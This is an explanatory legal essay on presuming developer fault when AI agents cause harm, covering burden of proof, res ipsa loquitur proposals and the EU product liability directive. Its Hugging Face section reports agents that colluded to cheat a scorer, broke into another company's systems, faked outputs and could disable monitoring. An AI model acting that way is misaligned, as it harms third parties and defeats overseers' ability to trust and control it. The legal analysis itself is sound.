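# Should law presume developer responsibility when autonomous AI agents cause harm?

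## Who must prove what when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or operating devices, without a person's approval of each step. Because agents act directly on the world, their mistakes can harm people who never chose to use one. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, described a small example from Australia in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. People who suffer more serious losses may sue. Claimants ordinarily have to prove their own case, although the companies that built and sold the agent hold most of the evidence about it.

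A rebuttable presumption requires a court to treat one fact as true once the claimant has proved another, unless the other side disproves it. A legislature could use one to presume something about the model's developer that an injured person would otherwise have to prove. How much this would help the injured person depends on which fact the court presumes and how much evidence the developer needs to rebut it.

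### The parties, and a burst pipe

Most agents involve more than one company. The developer trains and supplies the model the agent runs on. The deployer puts the agent to work, often in a product built on another company's model, and the user gives the agent its task. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add the recipient, a person who experiences the agent's action but had no part in producing it. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.

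In a hypothetical case, a householder leaves for two weeks in January and tells a home-management agent to keep the bills down. The agent turns off the heating. The temperature drops below freezing, a pipe bursts, and water does €40,000 of damage to the neighbour's flat below. One company developed the model, and another built the agent on it and sold the agent to the householder. The pipe also had an old valve, which might have failed that week even with the heating on.

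In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a legal statement on AI harms. Whittaker's summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that contracts will generally settle how the companies in the chain divide a loss among themselves. The neighbour has no contract with any of them and, like any outsider, has to rely on tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm.

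### What a claim requires

The most common tort is negligence. An American claimant must ordinarily prove four things, according to *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty, usually one of reasonable care, and breached it by acting carelessly, which is what "fault" means. The claimant must also show that they suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused it. To prove causation, they must show that the damage would not have happened without the breach and that the connection was direct enough to justify holding the defendant liable. Whether the connection was direct enough usually depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

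A soaked ceiling easily satisfies the damage element, though courts are warier of purely financial losses, so a business that lost only revenue to somebody's agent would face an extra obstacle. Duty and foreseeability are harder for the neighbour to prove, at least against the developer. On the Taskforce's reading of English law, as Whittaker reports it, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for the harm the application does, but the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. The neighbour would therefore probably have a stronger case against a company that sells software for running homes, which must think about frozen pipes, than against one that trains a language model and may never have thought about boilers.

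Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused, however careful it was. Product liability already works this way for defective goods, and some bills would apply strict liability to AI companies. A claimant in an American product case need not show carelessness but, according to the Congressional Research Service, must still show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. The old valve is therefore as much of a problem for the neighbour here as in negligence. Strict liability may also be unavailable for AI. Whittaker notes that English law currently confines strict product liability to tangible goods, so pure software is unlikely to count. The American law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as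 socially useful. For now, most claimants must therefore rely on negligence.

For the burst pipe, the neighbour's position looks roughly like this:

| Fact the neighbour needs | Where the evidence is | Can the neighbour prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Water from upstairs did €40,000 of damage | Photographs, repair invoices | Yes |
| The heating was off before the pipe burst | Thermostat data, the user's account | Probably |
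| The agent turned it off, and not the user | The deployer's log of the agent's actions | Only with the log |
| The model was at fault, and not the deployer's settings or the user's vague instruction | Records of both companies | No |
| The developer took too little care | The developer's test results and risk assessments | No |
| The pipe would have held with the heating on | The pipe, the valve, expert opinion | Doubtful |
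| The developer could have prevented the shutdown | Contracts and technical permissions between the companies | No |

### Why the evidence is hard to get

Proof is difficult partly because of how the model works. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a vending machine, whose response to each button is fixed in advance by a person, with a system that derives its own rules from examples. In the burst-pipe case, no programmer wrote an instruction to turn off the heating in January. The calculation behind the decision may be too large for even the developer to explain in human terms, and techniques that explain it afterwards only approximate what the model did. Asking the agent does not help much either, because a language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning that, Reed and colleagues warn, has no necessary connection with the truth.

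An expert also cannot count on running the agent again and seeing it repeat the mistake, because agents adapt and their behaviour can drift as interactions accumulate. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if the specification in effect changes from one request to the next, there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human. Agents can also delegate tasks to sub-agents, and *Operational Agency* (2026) cites earlier research by Chan and colleagues, who found no method for determining when an agent has created one. If the home-management agent had passed the job of saving energy to another program, the neighbour's expert might be reading the wrong program's log.

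Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is divided along the chain of developers, deployers and users. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own circumstances best but may not know about failure modes the developer has already found. Commercial confidentiality keeps much of this knowledge from being passed down the chain, and some risks arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's. For example, a model with a harmless tendency to take instructions literally, connected to a boiler control with no minimum temperature, could cause the shutdown without either company having noticed a danger.

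A court must also decide which of these contributions to treat as *the* cause, and people seem to have leanings before they hear any technical evidence. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants preferred to blame a human over an AI even when both had made the same decision. When the researchers split the AI system into an agentic tool and a language model, participants judged the agentic tool more causal. The study measured lay opinion rather than verdicts, but if judges and juries share these leanings, they would blame the householder and the deployer more readily than the developer.

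Defendants hold most of whatever written evidence exists. Full information about how companies manage risk is not public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links this gap to the difficulty of tracing harms to specific design choices. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios, but a private individual harmed by an agent has far less leverage than a state attorney general.

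Some lawyers think these arguments are weaker than they seem. Herbosch argues that writers on AI exaggerate its unpredictability, since the general type of output is usually foreseeable even if the particular output is not. Herbosch also argues that courts have long handled similar uncertainty in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with better treatment. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's similar finding on English law, that the difficulties of proving causation are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. An accident can also be evidence in itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the system's inner workings.

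These arguments are persuasive about the legal concepts, but they do less to solve the neighbour's problem of proof. Negligence can describe what went wrong in the burst-pipe case, and it was easy to foresee that an agent with access to a boiler and orders to save money might turn the heat down too far. A shutdown in freezing weather suggests that somebody was careless, but it does not show whether that was the developer, the deployer or the user. English courts sometimes relax the but-for test and ask only whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage. But as Mishcon de Reya describes the principle, it applies where several parties have each breached a duty, so the neighbour would first need to prove breach. Presumptions directly address this problem of proof. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) also separates this problem from the conceptual one, arguing that where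 the harm was plainly foreseeable, what remains is an evidentiary failure caused by one side holding the information.

### The burden of production and the burden of persuasion

"Burden of proof" has long meant two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be decided. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the confusion between them back through the nineteenth century and decided two cases whose outcomes depended on the difference.

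Michael Santoro hurt his back and neck at work, was diagnosed with nerve cancer within a few months, and died shortly afterwards. His widow claimed benefits, arguing that the injury had disabled him and caused his death. The administrative judge found the evidence equally strong on both sides and awarded her the benefits, because the Department of Labor had a "true doubt" rule under which claimants won ties. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because federal law put the burden of persuasion on the person seeking benefits. On the same evidence, she therefore lost.

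A presumption can shift the burden of producing evidence or the burden of persuasion. Under Rule 301 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the party facing a presumption in a civil case must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion "remains on the party who had it originally", unless a federal statute or another of the rules provides otherwise. The draft that the Supreme Court sent to Congress in 1973 would have made the party facing the presumption prove that the presumed fact was more probably false than true, according to *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*, but Congress enacted a weaker rule.

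However, federal Rule 301 would not govern most injury claims against AI companies, even in federal court. Under Rule 302, state law determines the effect of a presumption wherever state law supplies the claim, and American tort law is mostly state law. That effect varies by state. Minnesota's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* shifts only the burden of production. The North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) requires the opponent to prove that the presumed fact is more likely false than true, in nearly the words that Congress declined to adopt. A statute that created a presumption against AI developers without specifying which burden it shifts could therefore produce different results in the two states.

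### A presumption, step by step

A federal scheme for injured dock workers shows how the burden of proof works in practice. The Department of Justice's brief in *American Grain Trimmers v. OWCP* describes the case of Paul Janich, a foreman with a long history of heart trouble who collapsed and died on a Great Lakes dock in 1992 while stopping the loading of a barge in heavy rain.

The trigger is the fact a claimant must prove before a presumption applies. Janich's widow had to show that he suffered harm and that his working conditions could have caused it. His doctor's testimony that exertion or stress could have set off the cardiac arrest was enough. The presumed fact was that his working conditions *had* caused the harm, and the judge had to accept this unless the employer answered with "substantial evidence," meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support the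 opposite conclusion.

To rebut the presumption, the employer called a cardiologist who thought the death was unrelated to work. But there had been no autopsy, and the cardiologist conceded that the exact cause was speculative and that the final weeks of work might have contributed. The appeals court held that such hedged testimony did not meet the employer's burden of production, so the presumption stood and the widow won. All eleven judges agreed on the legal test, but five dissented because they thought the cardiologist's testimony was enough to meet that burden.

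If the dissenters had prevailed, the presumption would have dropped out of the case. The judge would have weighed all the evidence afresh, and because the widow still had the burden of persuasion, she would have lost if the evidence was evenly balanced. The doctor's testimony would have kept whatever weight it had, but she could no longer have relied on the presumption to make up for missing evidence.

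The missing autopsy hurt the employer because the employer had to produce evidence. An opaque model could likewise hurt whichever party has that burden. Without a presumption, the neighbour could lose because nobody can tell why the agent acted as it did. If the developer must produce evidence, the missing explanation counts against the developer instead, though the five dissents show that judges can differ widely on how much certainty to require.

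Suppose a statute presumes that the shutdown caused the burst once the neighbour proves that the agent turned off the heating in freezing weather. If the developer offers no evidence, the neighbour wins on causation under either version of the presumption. Now suppose the developer produces a competent report blaming the valve, and the court finds frost and valve equally likely. Under a presumption of the Minnesota kind, the report ends the presumption and the neighbour recovers nothing. Under North Dakota's, the neighbour wins on causation because the developer has not shown that the valve was the likelier cause. Neither version helps if the neighbour cannot first prove the shutdown, and here that proof depends on the deployer's log.

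### Fault, causation and control

A legislature could presume any of the three groups of facts that the neighbour cannot establish. Under a presumption of fault, the law would treat the developer as careless once the neighbour proved the trigger. The developer would then have to produce its test results and risk assessments to show otherwise, though the neighbour would still have to address the valve.

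Under a presumption of causation, the injured person does not have to prove what caused the harm, but must still prove carelessness unless liability is strict. In product cases, a court can also presume a defect, meaning that the product failed to provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The European Union's new product liability directive contains both presumptions.

A presumption of control, which concerns who answers for the agent, would treat a named party as having directed the agent or having been able to prevent its conduct. An employer generally answers for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, but that rule does not extend to software. The UK Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person who could have committed the wrong. If a statute presumed that the developer was in control, the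 developer in the burst-pipe case could easily reply that the deployer connected the agent to the boiler and could have set a minimum temperature.

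## Presuming that the developer was careless

Courts have long let an accident serve as evidence that somebody was careless. This doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing itself speaks"), goes back to the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), which Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) applies to modern machines. In that case, a barrel of flour fell from the defendant's warehouse and injured a pedestrian. The defendant argued that the claim should fail because there was no direct evidence of what anyone inside had done wrong. The judge, Chief Baron Pollock, held that in some cases "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence."

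A person harmed by an AI agent knows little about how the developer tested it, just as the pedestrian knew little about the warehouse. Several legal scholars have proposed extending Pollock's doctrine to AI or using it as the basis for a stronger presumption of fault.

### When an accident counts as evidence

Nearly every American state recognises res ipsa loquitur, though the details vary. The Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, list the usual conditions. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence, and the evidence must point to the defendant rather than someone else.

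To decide whether it does, courts often ask if the defendant had "exclusive control" of the thing that caused the injury. William Prosser, the lead drafter of the Second Restatement, thought this test misleading. If a car's axle suddenly breaks, the driver controlled the car, but the obvious suspect is the company that supplied it. Casey prefers to ask whether the evidence sufficiently rules out other people's conduct. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also finds control unhelpful for AI, because it does little to separate accidents that suggest a careless developer from those that do not. Ramakrishnan favours the Third Restatement's version, which asks whether such accidents ordinarily happen through the negligence of a class of people to which the defendant belongs.

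On any of these versions, the claimant must still connect the negligence to a particular defendant, which is hard when several companies helped make the product. Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The Supreme Court of California allowed the inference of negligence against everyone who had charge of him while he was unconscious, and left them to explain what had happened. An outsider suing a developer and a deployer has a similar problem. However, the staff in *Ybarra* were all looking after the patient, whereas a developer may not know who the deployer's customers are, let alone which outsiders they might affect.

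In most states, the doctrine only allows the jury to infer negligence. This satisfies the claimant's burden of production, so the case cannot fail for lack of direct evidence. The jury may still find for the defendant, even if the defendant offers no evidence. In a few states, Casey notes, the doctrine creates a rebuttable presumption of negligence, so a defendant that offers no evidence loses on that issue.

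### Four proposals

The proposals differ mainly in what the claimant must prove first.

Casey's proposal covers robots acting without a human in control, and Casey defines robots broadly enough to include software. After an accident, investigators would check the robot's data log for evidence that a person was negligent. If they found none, the court would infer that the robot was defective or its manufacturer negligent, without anyone having to find a faulty line of code. The manufacturer could then produce evidence to clear itself, and if it had none, the jury could hold it liable. Claimants have already used this kind of inference against Toyota over cars that accelerated without warning.

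Casey's main evidence comes from California, which requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report their crashes. The state recorded at least 120 crashes between 2014 and September 2018, and the vehicle was driving itself in 86 of them. According to Casey, the authorities assigned blame in every case without reading the software, and they blamed the vehicle in only two of the 86.

This record is encouraging, but a police report does not always settle who was at fault. In December 2017 an automated car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes in San Francisco, returned to its original lane and hit a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors. In 2018 an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The local police chief said that no human driver could have reacted in time, because she had stepped out of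 the shadows. But the car also had lidar and radar, which do not need daylight, and investigators later blamed Uber. To judge whether an accident "ordinarily" involves negligence, a court has to know what the machine could do. Courts know this fairly well for cars, which also carry cameras and must follow a highway code, but much less well for agents that run homes or write software.

Ramakrishnan would let a claimant who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned reach the jury without any further evidence that the developer was careless. He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions when it does something that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort like fraud. Under the second, it malfunctions when it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or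 by third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

The reasoning is that such behaviour usually means the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Many states already allow a similar inference in product liability, where an obvious malfunction can be enough evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan also supports the presumption because claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many of the leading independent testers of AI models used to work for AI companies, may still hold shares in them, and depend on them for access to the models.

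*Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (Rachum-Twaig, 2020) proposes that the law presume a company negligent if it fails to take certain precautions. The company would have to monitor its robots for unusual behaviour and warn people at risk, build in a way to shut the robots down, and keep repairing them after sale. A company that met these duties would have a "quasi-safe harbour", in which product liability would not apply and the claimant would have to prove negligence. The duties could fall on the designer, the operator or even the user, depending on who was best placed to carry them out.

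This gives companies a clear list to work from, but it may not help claimants much. To use the presumption, a claimant would apparently have to show that the company had neglected a duty, but the company holds the records of its own monitoring. The duties can also conflict with safety. Rachum-Twaig acknowledges that a careless shutdown could be negligent. For example, a developer that remotely switched off a home-management agent in winter might leave nothing controlling the boiler.

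Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, would have courts presume a malfunction, without proof of any particular failure, whenever someone uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions affecting individuals. The developer or vendor would then have to explain the decision, since it is best able to do so. Hiller and Sewell apply the idea to employment discrimination, where a rejected applicant may never learn why the software turned them down.

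The trigger is a poorer fit for agents that cause physical damage. Nearly every advanced agent is opaque, so the presumption could apply very widely, but only if a court treated turning off a boiler as a consequential decision affecting an individual. An agent can also malfunction without the developer having been careless, so an injured person suing for negligence would still need a reason to blame the developer for the malfunction.

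| Proposal | What the claimant proves | Effect | The company's answer | Does the burden of persuasion shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | A robot acting without human control caused harm, and the log shows no human negligence | Jury may infer a defect or negligence | Evidence that clears the manufacturer | No, except where state law says so |
| Ramakrishnan | The model acted like a human wrongdoer or violated a clear safety expectation | Claimant reaches the jury on carelessness | Evidence of reasonable care | Only in a stronger, optional version |
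| Rachum-Twaig | The company neglected monitoring, shutdown or repair duties | Court presumes negligence | Proof that it met the duties | Apparently yes |
| Hiller and Sewell | An opaque, advanced system made a consequential decision | Court presumes a malfunction | An explanation of the decision | Probably not |

Rachum-Twaig describes shifting the burden of proving negligence "back" to claimants once a company has met its duties, which implies that the company bears it until then. Ramakrishnan mentions that a judge could go further than the basic doctrine and tell the jury to find for the claimant unless the developer proves that it was not negligent. Hiller and Sewell propose a duty to explain, which sounds like a burden of production. In a claim under federal law, Rule 301 would ordinarily allow a judge-made presumption to shift only that burden.

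### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a useful test because the public knows an unusual amount about it. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was meant to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and 700 agents joined it. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

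Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, so their findings provide very little evidence about whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls this a public nuisance and describes the company's promises about safety as deceptive. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the allegations cover monitoring as well as safeguards.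 Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta blames the Hugging Face hack on the lack of safeguards.

As reported, California is not suing for negligence, so a presumption of fault would probably make no difference to its case. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would already know whose agents broke in and would have little trouble identifying a defendant, because OpenAI developed the models, put the agents to work and set the task. The main difficulty would be proving carelessness, because Hugging Face would need to know what OpenAI had tested beforehand, what its staff had noticed, and whether a reasonable company would have stopped the exercise. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI would look careless if its staff knew about this in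 May and did nothing, but the case against it would be weaker if they had no realistic way of noticing. Under a presumption of fault, OpenAI would have to produce evidence on these points or risk losing.

Ramakrishnan's trigger fits this case best. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it, so Hugging Face could reach the jury with facts that OpenAI has already announced. Negligence also covers models that escape during internal testing, while product liability may not cover them.

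Casey's approach would probably lead to the same result, but it depends on the agents' logs. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately produced false outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. These were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts. Still, using a machine's log to settle who was at fault requires a log that the machine cannot edit.

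Rachum-Twaig's presumption would depend on the quality of OpenAI's monitoring and shutdown controls, which the parties would dispute. According to Boone, California notes in its complaint that OpenAI had found that agents it deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A court would have to decide whether a company has met a duty to monitor its agents if they can turn the monitoring off. Hiller and Sewell's presumption would be harder to apply, since the agents were not making a decision about any individual.

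Even if the court presumed that OpenAI was careless, Hugging Face might recover little. Much of its loss would probably be the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems, and tort law often gives no remedy for purely financial loss. The presumption would not help Hugging Face if OpenAI owed it no duty to prevent that loss. Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar hypothetical, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but the company has to spend heavily on protecting itself. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that courts recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents that commit such wrongs.

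### When careful developers also have failures

Some public officials already treat the break-in as evidence of carelessness. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that believe the incident shows a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly. But in response to the California suit, an OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this objection some support. It says that Anthropic had reported similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. If careful developers also have such failures, a failure may not show that the developer was careless.

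How strongly an incident suggests carelessness depends partly on how often careful companies have incidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 companies run similar agents and 100 of them test carelessly. In a given year, 5% of the careless companies and 1% of the careful ones have a serious incident. That makes five incidents at careless companies and nine at careful ones, so only about 36% of the companies that had an incident were careless, even though carelessness made an incident five times as likely. If only 0.1% of careful companies had incidents, the figure would be about 85%.

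The right trigger can therefore make a large difference. In Casey's California figures, the vehicle was to blame in two cases out of 86, so mere involvement in a crash is poor evidence against it. Running a red light would be stronger evidence. Ramakrishnan's narrower trigger is meant to pick out conduct of that kind. Whether it succeeds depends on how often careful developers' agents behave like criminals, and nobody can work that out from a handful of publicised incidents. It would help if companies logged incidents systematically and investigated the worst, as METR wants.

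The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have decided not to release the model, an argument that does not depend on incident rates. In a 1951 case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, if every laboratory has the same problem, they may all be taking too much risk.

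That is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable harm is nobody's fault. It is less convincing as a reason to presume fault, because a court would still have to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, and it could learn little about either from a single incident. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

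In July 2026, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, identified a related problem with the meaning of "malfunction" in strict product liability. The Third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This works for airbags, which manufacturers design to inflate under particular physical conditions. An airbag that meets its specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. But developers typically write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer intended and counts as a malfunction, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for adding safety measures that cannot work every time.

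Geistfeld would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to be risk-free, so harm alone would not prove a malfunction.

A presumption of fault imposes a smaller tax of this kind, since a careful developer can rebut it, although only after paying lawyers. Ramakrishnan's definitions also avoid the problem Geistfeld describes, because neither depends on what the developer intended. The safety-expectation definition is close to Geistfeld's own test. The difference matters for bystanders, because a warning to the householder does not change what the neighbour downstairs expects, and Ramakrishnan explicitly counts the expectations of third parties.

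A presumption may also give claimants less reason to find out what the company did wrong, so the public would learn less. Ramakrishnan thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a strong case pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Claimants would still have a reason to investigate, because juries tend to award more when a company behaved badly. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges both that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed it to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

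### The burst pipe

For the burst pipe, Ramakrishnan's safety-expectation trigger looks like the best of the four, because anyone who lives below a flat can reasonably expect its home-management agent not to let the pipes freeze. The human-wrongdoer definition would not help, since turning off the heating is not a crime. Even with Ramakrishnan's trigger, the neighbour would need the deployer's log to prove that the agent turned off the heating.

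The presumption should probably be somewhat stronger than Ramakrishnan's basic version, under which a jury could excuse a developer that offered no evidence. A better rule would require the court to find carelessness unless the developer produced evidence of care. There is less reason to shift the burden of persuasion as well. Nobody may ever be able to explain why the model turned off the boiler, but carelessness depends on what people did, such as which tests they ran, what results they saw and what instructions they gave the deployer. If developers have to produce their records of this, a court should rarely find the evidence evenly balanced. And if the invented figures above are roughly right, a rule that developers lose whenever the evidence is evenly balanced would wrongly treat many careful developers as careless.

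The rule would also have to cover the deployer, as in *Ybarra*, or each company could keep quiet and blame the other. Suppose the developer's records show that it tested the model with household devices, found that it took instructions to save money too literally, and told deployers to set a minimum temperature, but this deployer ignored the advice. The developer would then have rebutted the presumption, and the deployer almost certainly could not. If the records show instead that the developer found the problem and told nobody, the neighbour can prove negligence without the presumption. The presumption would decide the issue if the developer produced nothing, or offered only general assurances that it takes safety seriously.

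Even if the law presumed that the developer was careless, the neighbour would still have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, and could not rule out the old valve as the cause of the harm.

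## Presuming a defect and a causal link: the European rules

A new European Union product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will allow courts to presume that a product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both. It could therefore help the neighbour with the old valve, whom a presumption of carelessness does not help. A directive sets results that member states must achieve through their own laws, and they have until 9 December 2026 to implement this one.

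The directive imposes strict liability. It also defines software as a product, which lawyers used to dispute, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

### Which company answers for the agent

Liability falls mainly on manufacturers. In the burst-pipe case, the deployer built and sold the agent, so the deployer is the manufacturer, and the developer made a component, the model. A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it built into its product. The neighbour can therefore sue the deployer without finding out whether the model or the deployer's settings were to blame, which the neighbour had no means of proving. The householder's vague instruction does not reduce the claim, because a manufacturer stays fully liable when a third party also contributed to the damage.

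The developer is liable too if the model itself was defective and made the agent defective. The neighbour could then collect the whole €40,000 from either company. But a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The developer would probably argue that the deployer connected the model to a boiler without setting a minimum temperature. The deployer is therefore easier to hold liable, unless the developer sells its own agent to the public.

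### Five ways to a presumption

Under Article 10, the claimant must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The article also lists the situations in which a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both.

| What the claimant must establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | Defect |
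| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage, in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

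**Failure to disclose.** Suppose the neighbour asks the court for the deployer's log of the agent's actions. The neighbour must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and photographs of the ceiling, weather records and the householder's account would probably do. If the deployer withholds the log, the court must presume the agent was defective. If the deployer hands it over, the log should show whether the agent turned off the heating. The neighbour is better off either way. However, the deployer's refusal might not count against a developer that disclosed everything it was asked for.

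**Breach of a safety requirement.** The neighbour would need to find a law that the agent broke and that is meant to prevent this kind of damage. Breaking the developer's own safety policy or a voluntary industry standard would not be enough. If a regulation required heating software to keep unattended homes above 5°C, and this agent had no such limit, the neighbour could point to the missing limit without explaining how the model works. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, also give the example of a product without the legally required means to log its operation (Council of the EU, 2024). This presumption will be of little use in cases about agents until legislators write specific rules about what agents must and must not do.

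**Obvious malfunction.** A court will presume a defect if the neighbour proves that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, which is similar to the falling flour barrel. Asking an agent to save money during a winter holiday is certainly foreseeable use, but whether the agent obviously malfunctioned is more debatable. The neighbour would say that no sensible heating system lets a house freeze, and the deployer would reply that the agent was told to cut the bills and did. According to the recitals, the presumption is meant for cases in which nobody disputes the defect, and this one would be disputed. The neighbour must also prove that the malfunction caused the damage before the presumption applies, so the valve is an obstacle from the start.

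**Typical damage.** Once the neighbour has established that the agent was defective because it would let an empty house freeze, a burst pipe is just the damage one would expect. The court must then presume that the defect caused it, and the deployer has to bring evidence about the valve. According to the Council of the EU's text, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. There are plenty of these for frozen pipes. There are far fewer for agents that delete files or harass strangers, so the presumption will probably be weakest for the newest kinds of harm. (EU judges have already had to decide how far courts may infer a defect and a causal link from circumstantial evidence, in the vaccine case *W v Sanofi Pasteur*.)

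Article 10 presumes causation where it "has been established" that the product is defective, but does not state whether a presumed defect qualifies. If it does, a court could presume a defect because the deployer hides the log, then presume causation because burst pipes are typical of that defect. The neighbour would have to prove little beyond the water damage. However, a court that presumes a defect because a log is missing does not know what the defect was, so it can hardly decide which damage is typical of it.

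**Excessive difficulty.** The last presumption is the one most obviously written with AI in mind. The recitals give machine learning as a reason a case may be too complex to prove, and also cover causal links that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove this or explain which features of the system cause the difficulty. The claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

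This rule should work well for the neighbour in establishing the defect, because the model is opaque, but it may not help with causation. A plumber could assess whether an old valve would have held in a heated house, so a court could reasonably find that proving this is not excessively difficult. The neighbour would have a better argument if the repair crew had thrown the valve away, because the directive gives technical complexity only as its main example of difficulty, and missing evidence could also count.

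Even then, the presumption's benefit depends on the country. Suppose the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult and puts the chance that frost burst the pipe at 60%. Many European courts ordinarily require a much higher probability, so the neighbour would lose without the presumption. With it, 60% should count as likely, and the deployer would have to rebut the presumption. In Ireland, where civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, the neighbour would win at 60% anyway. The presumption would help an Irish claimant only if "likely" can mean less than an even chance, and the directive does not define the word.

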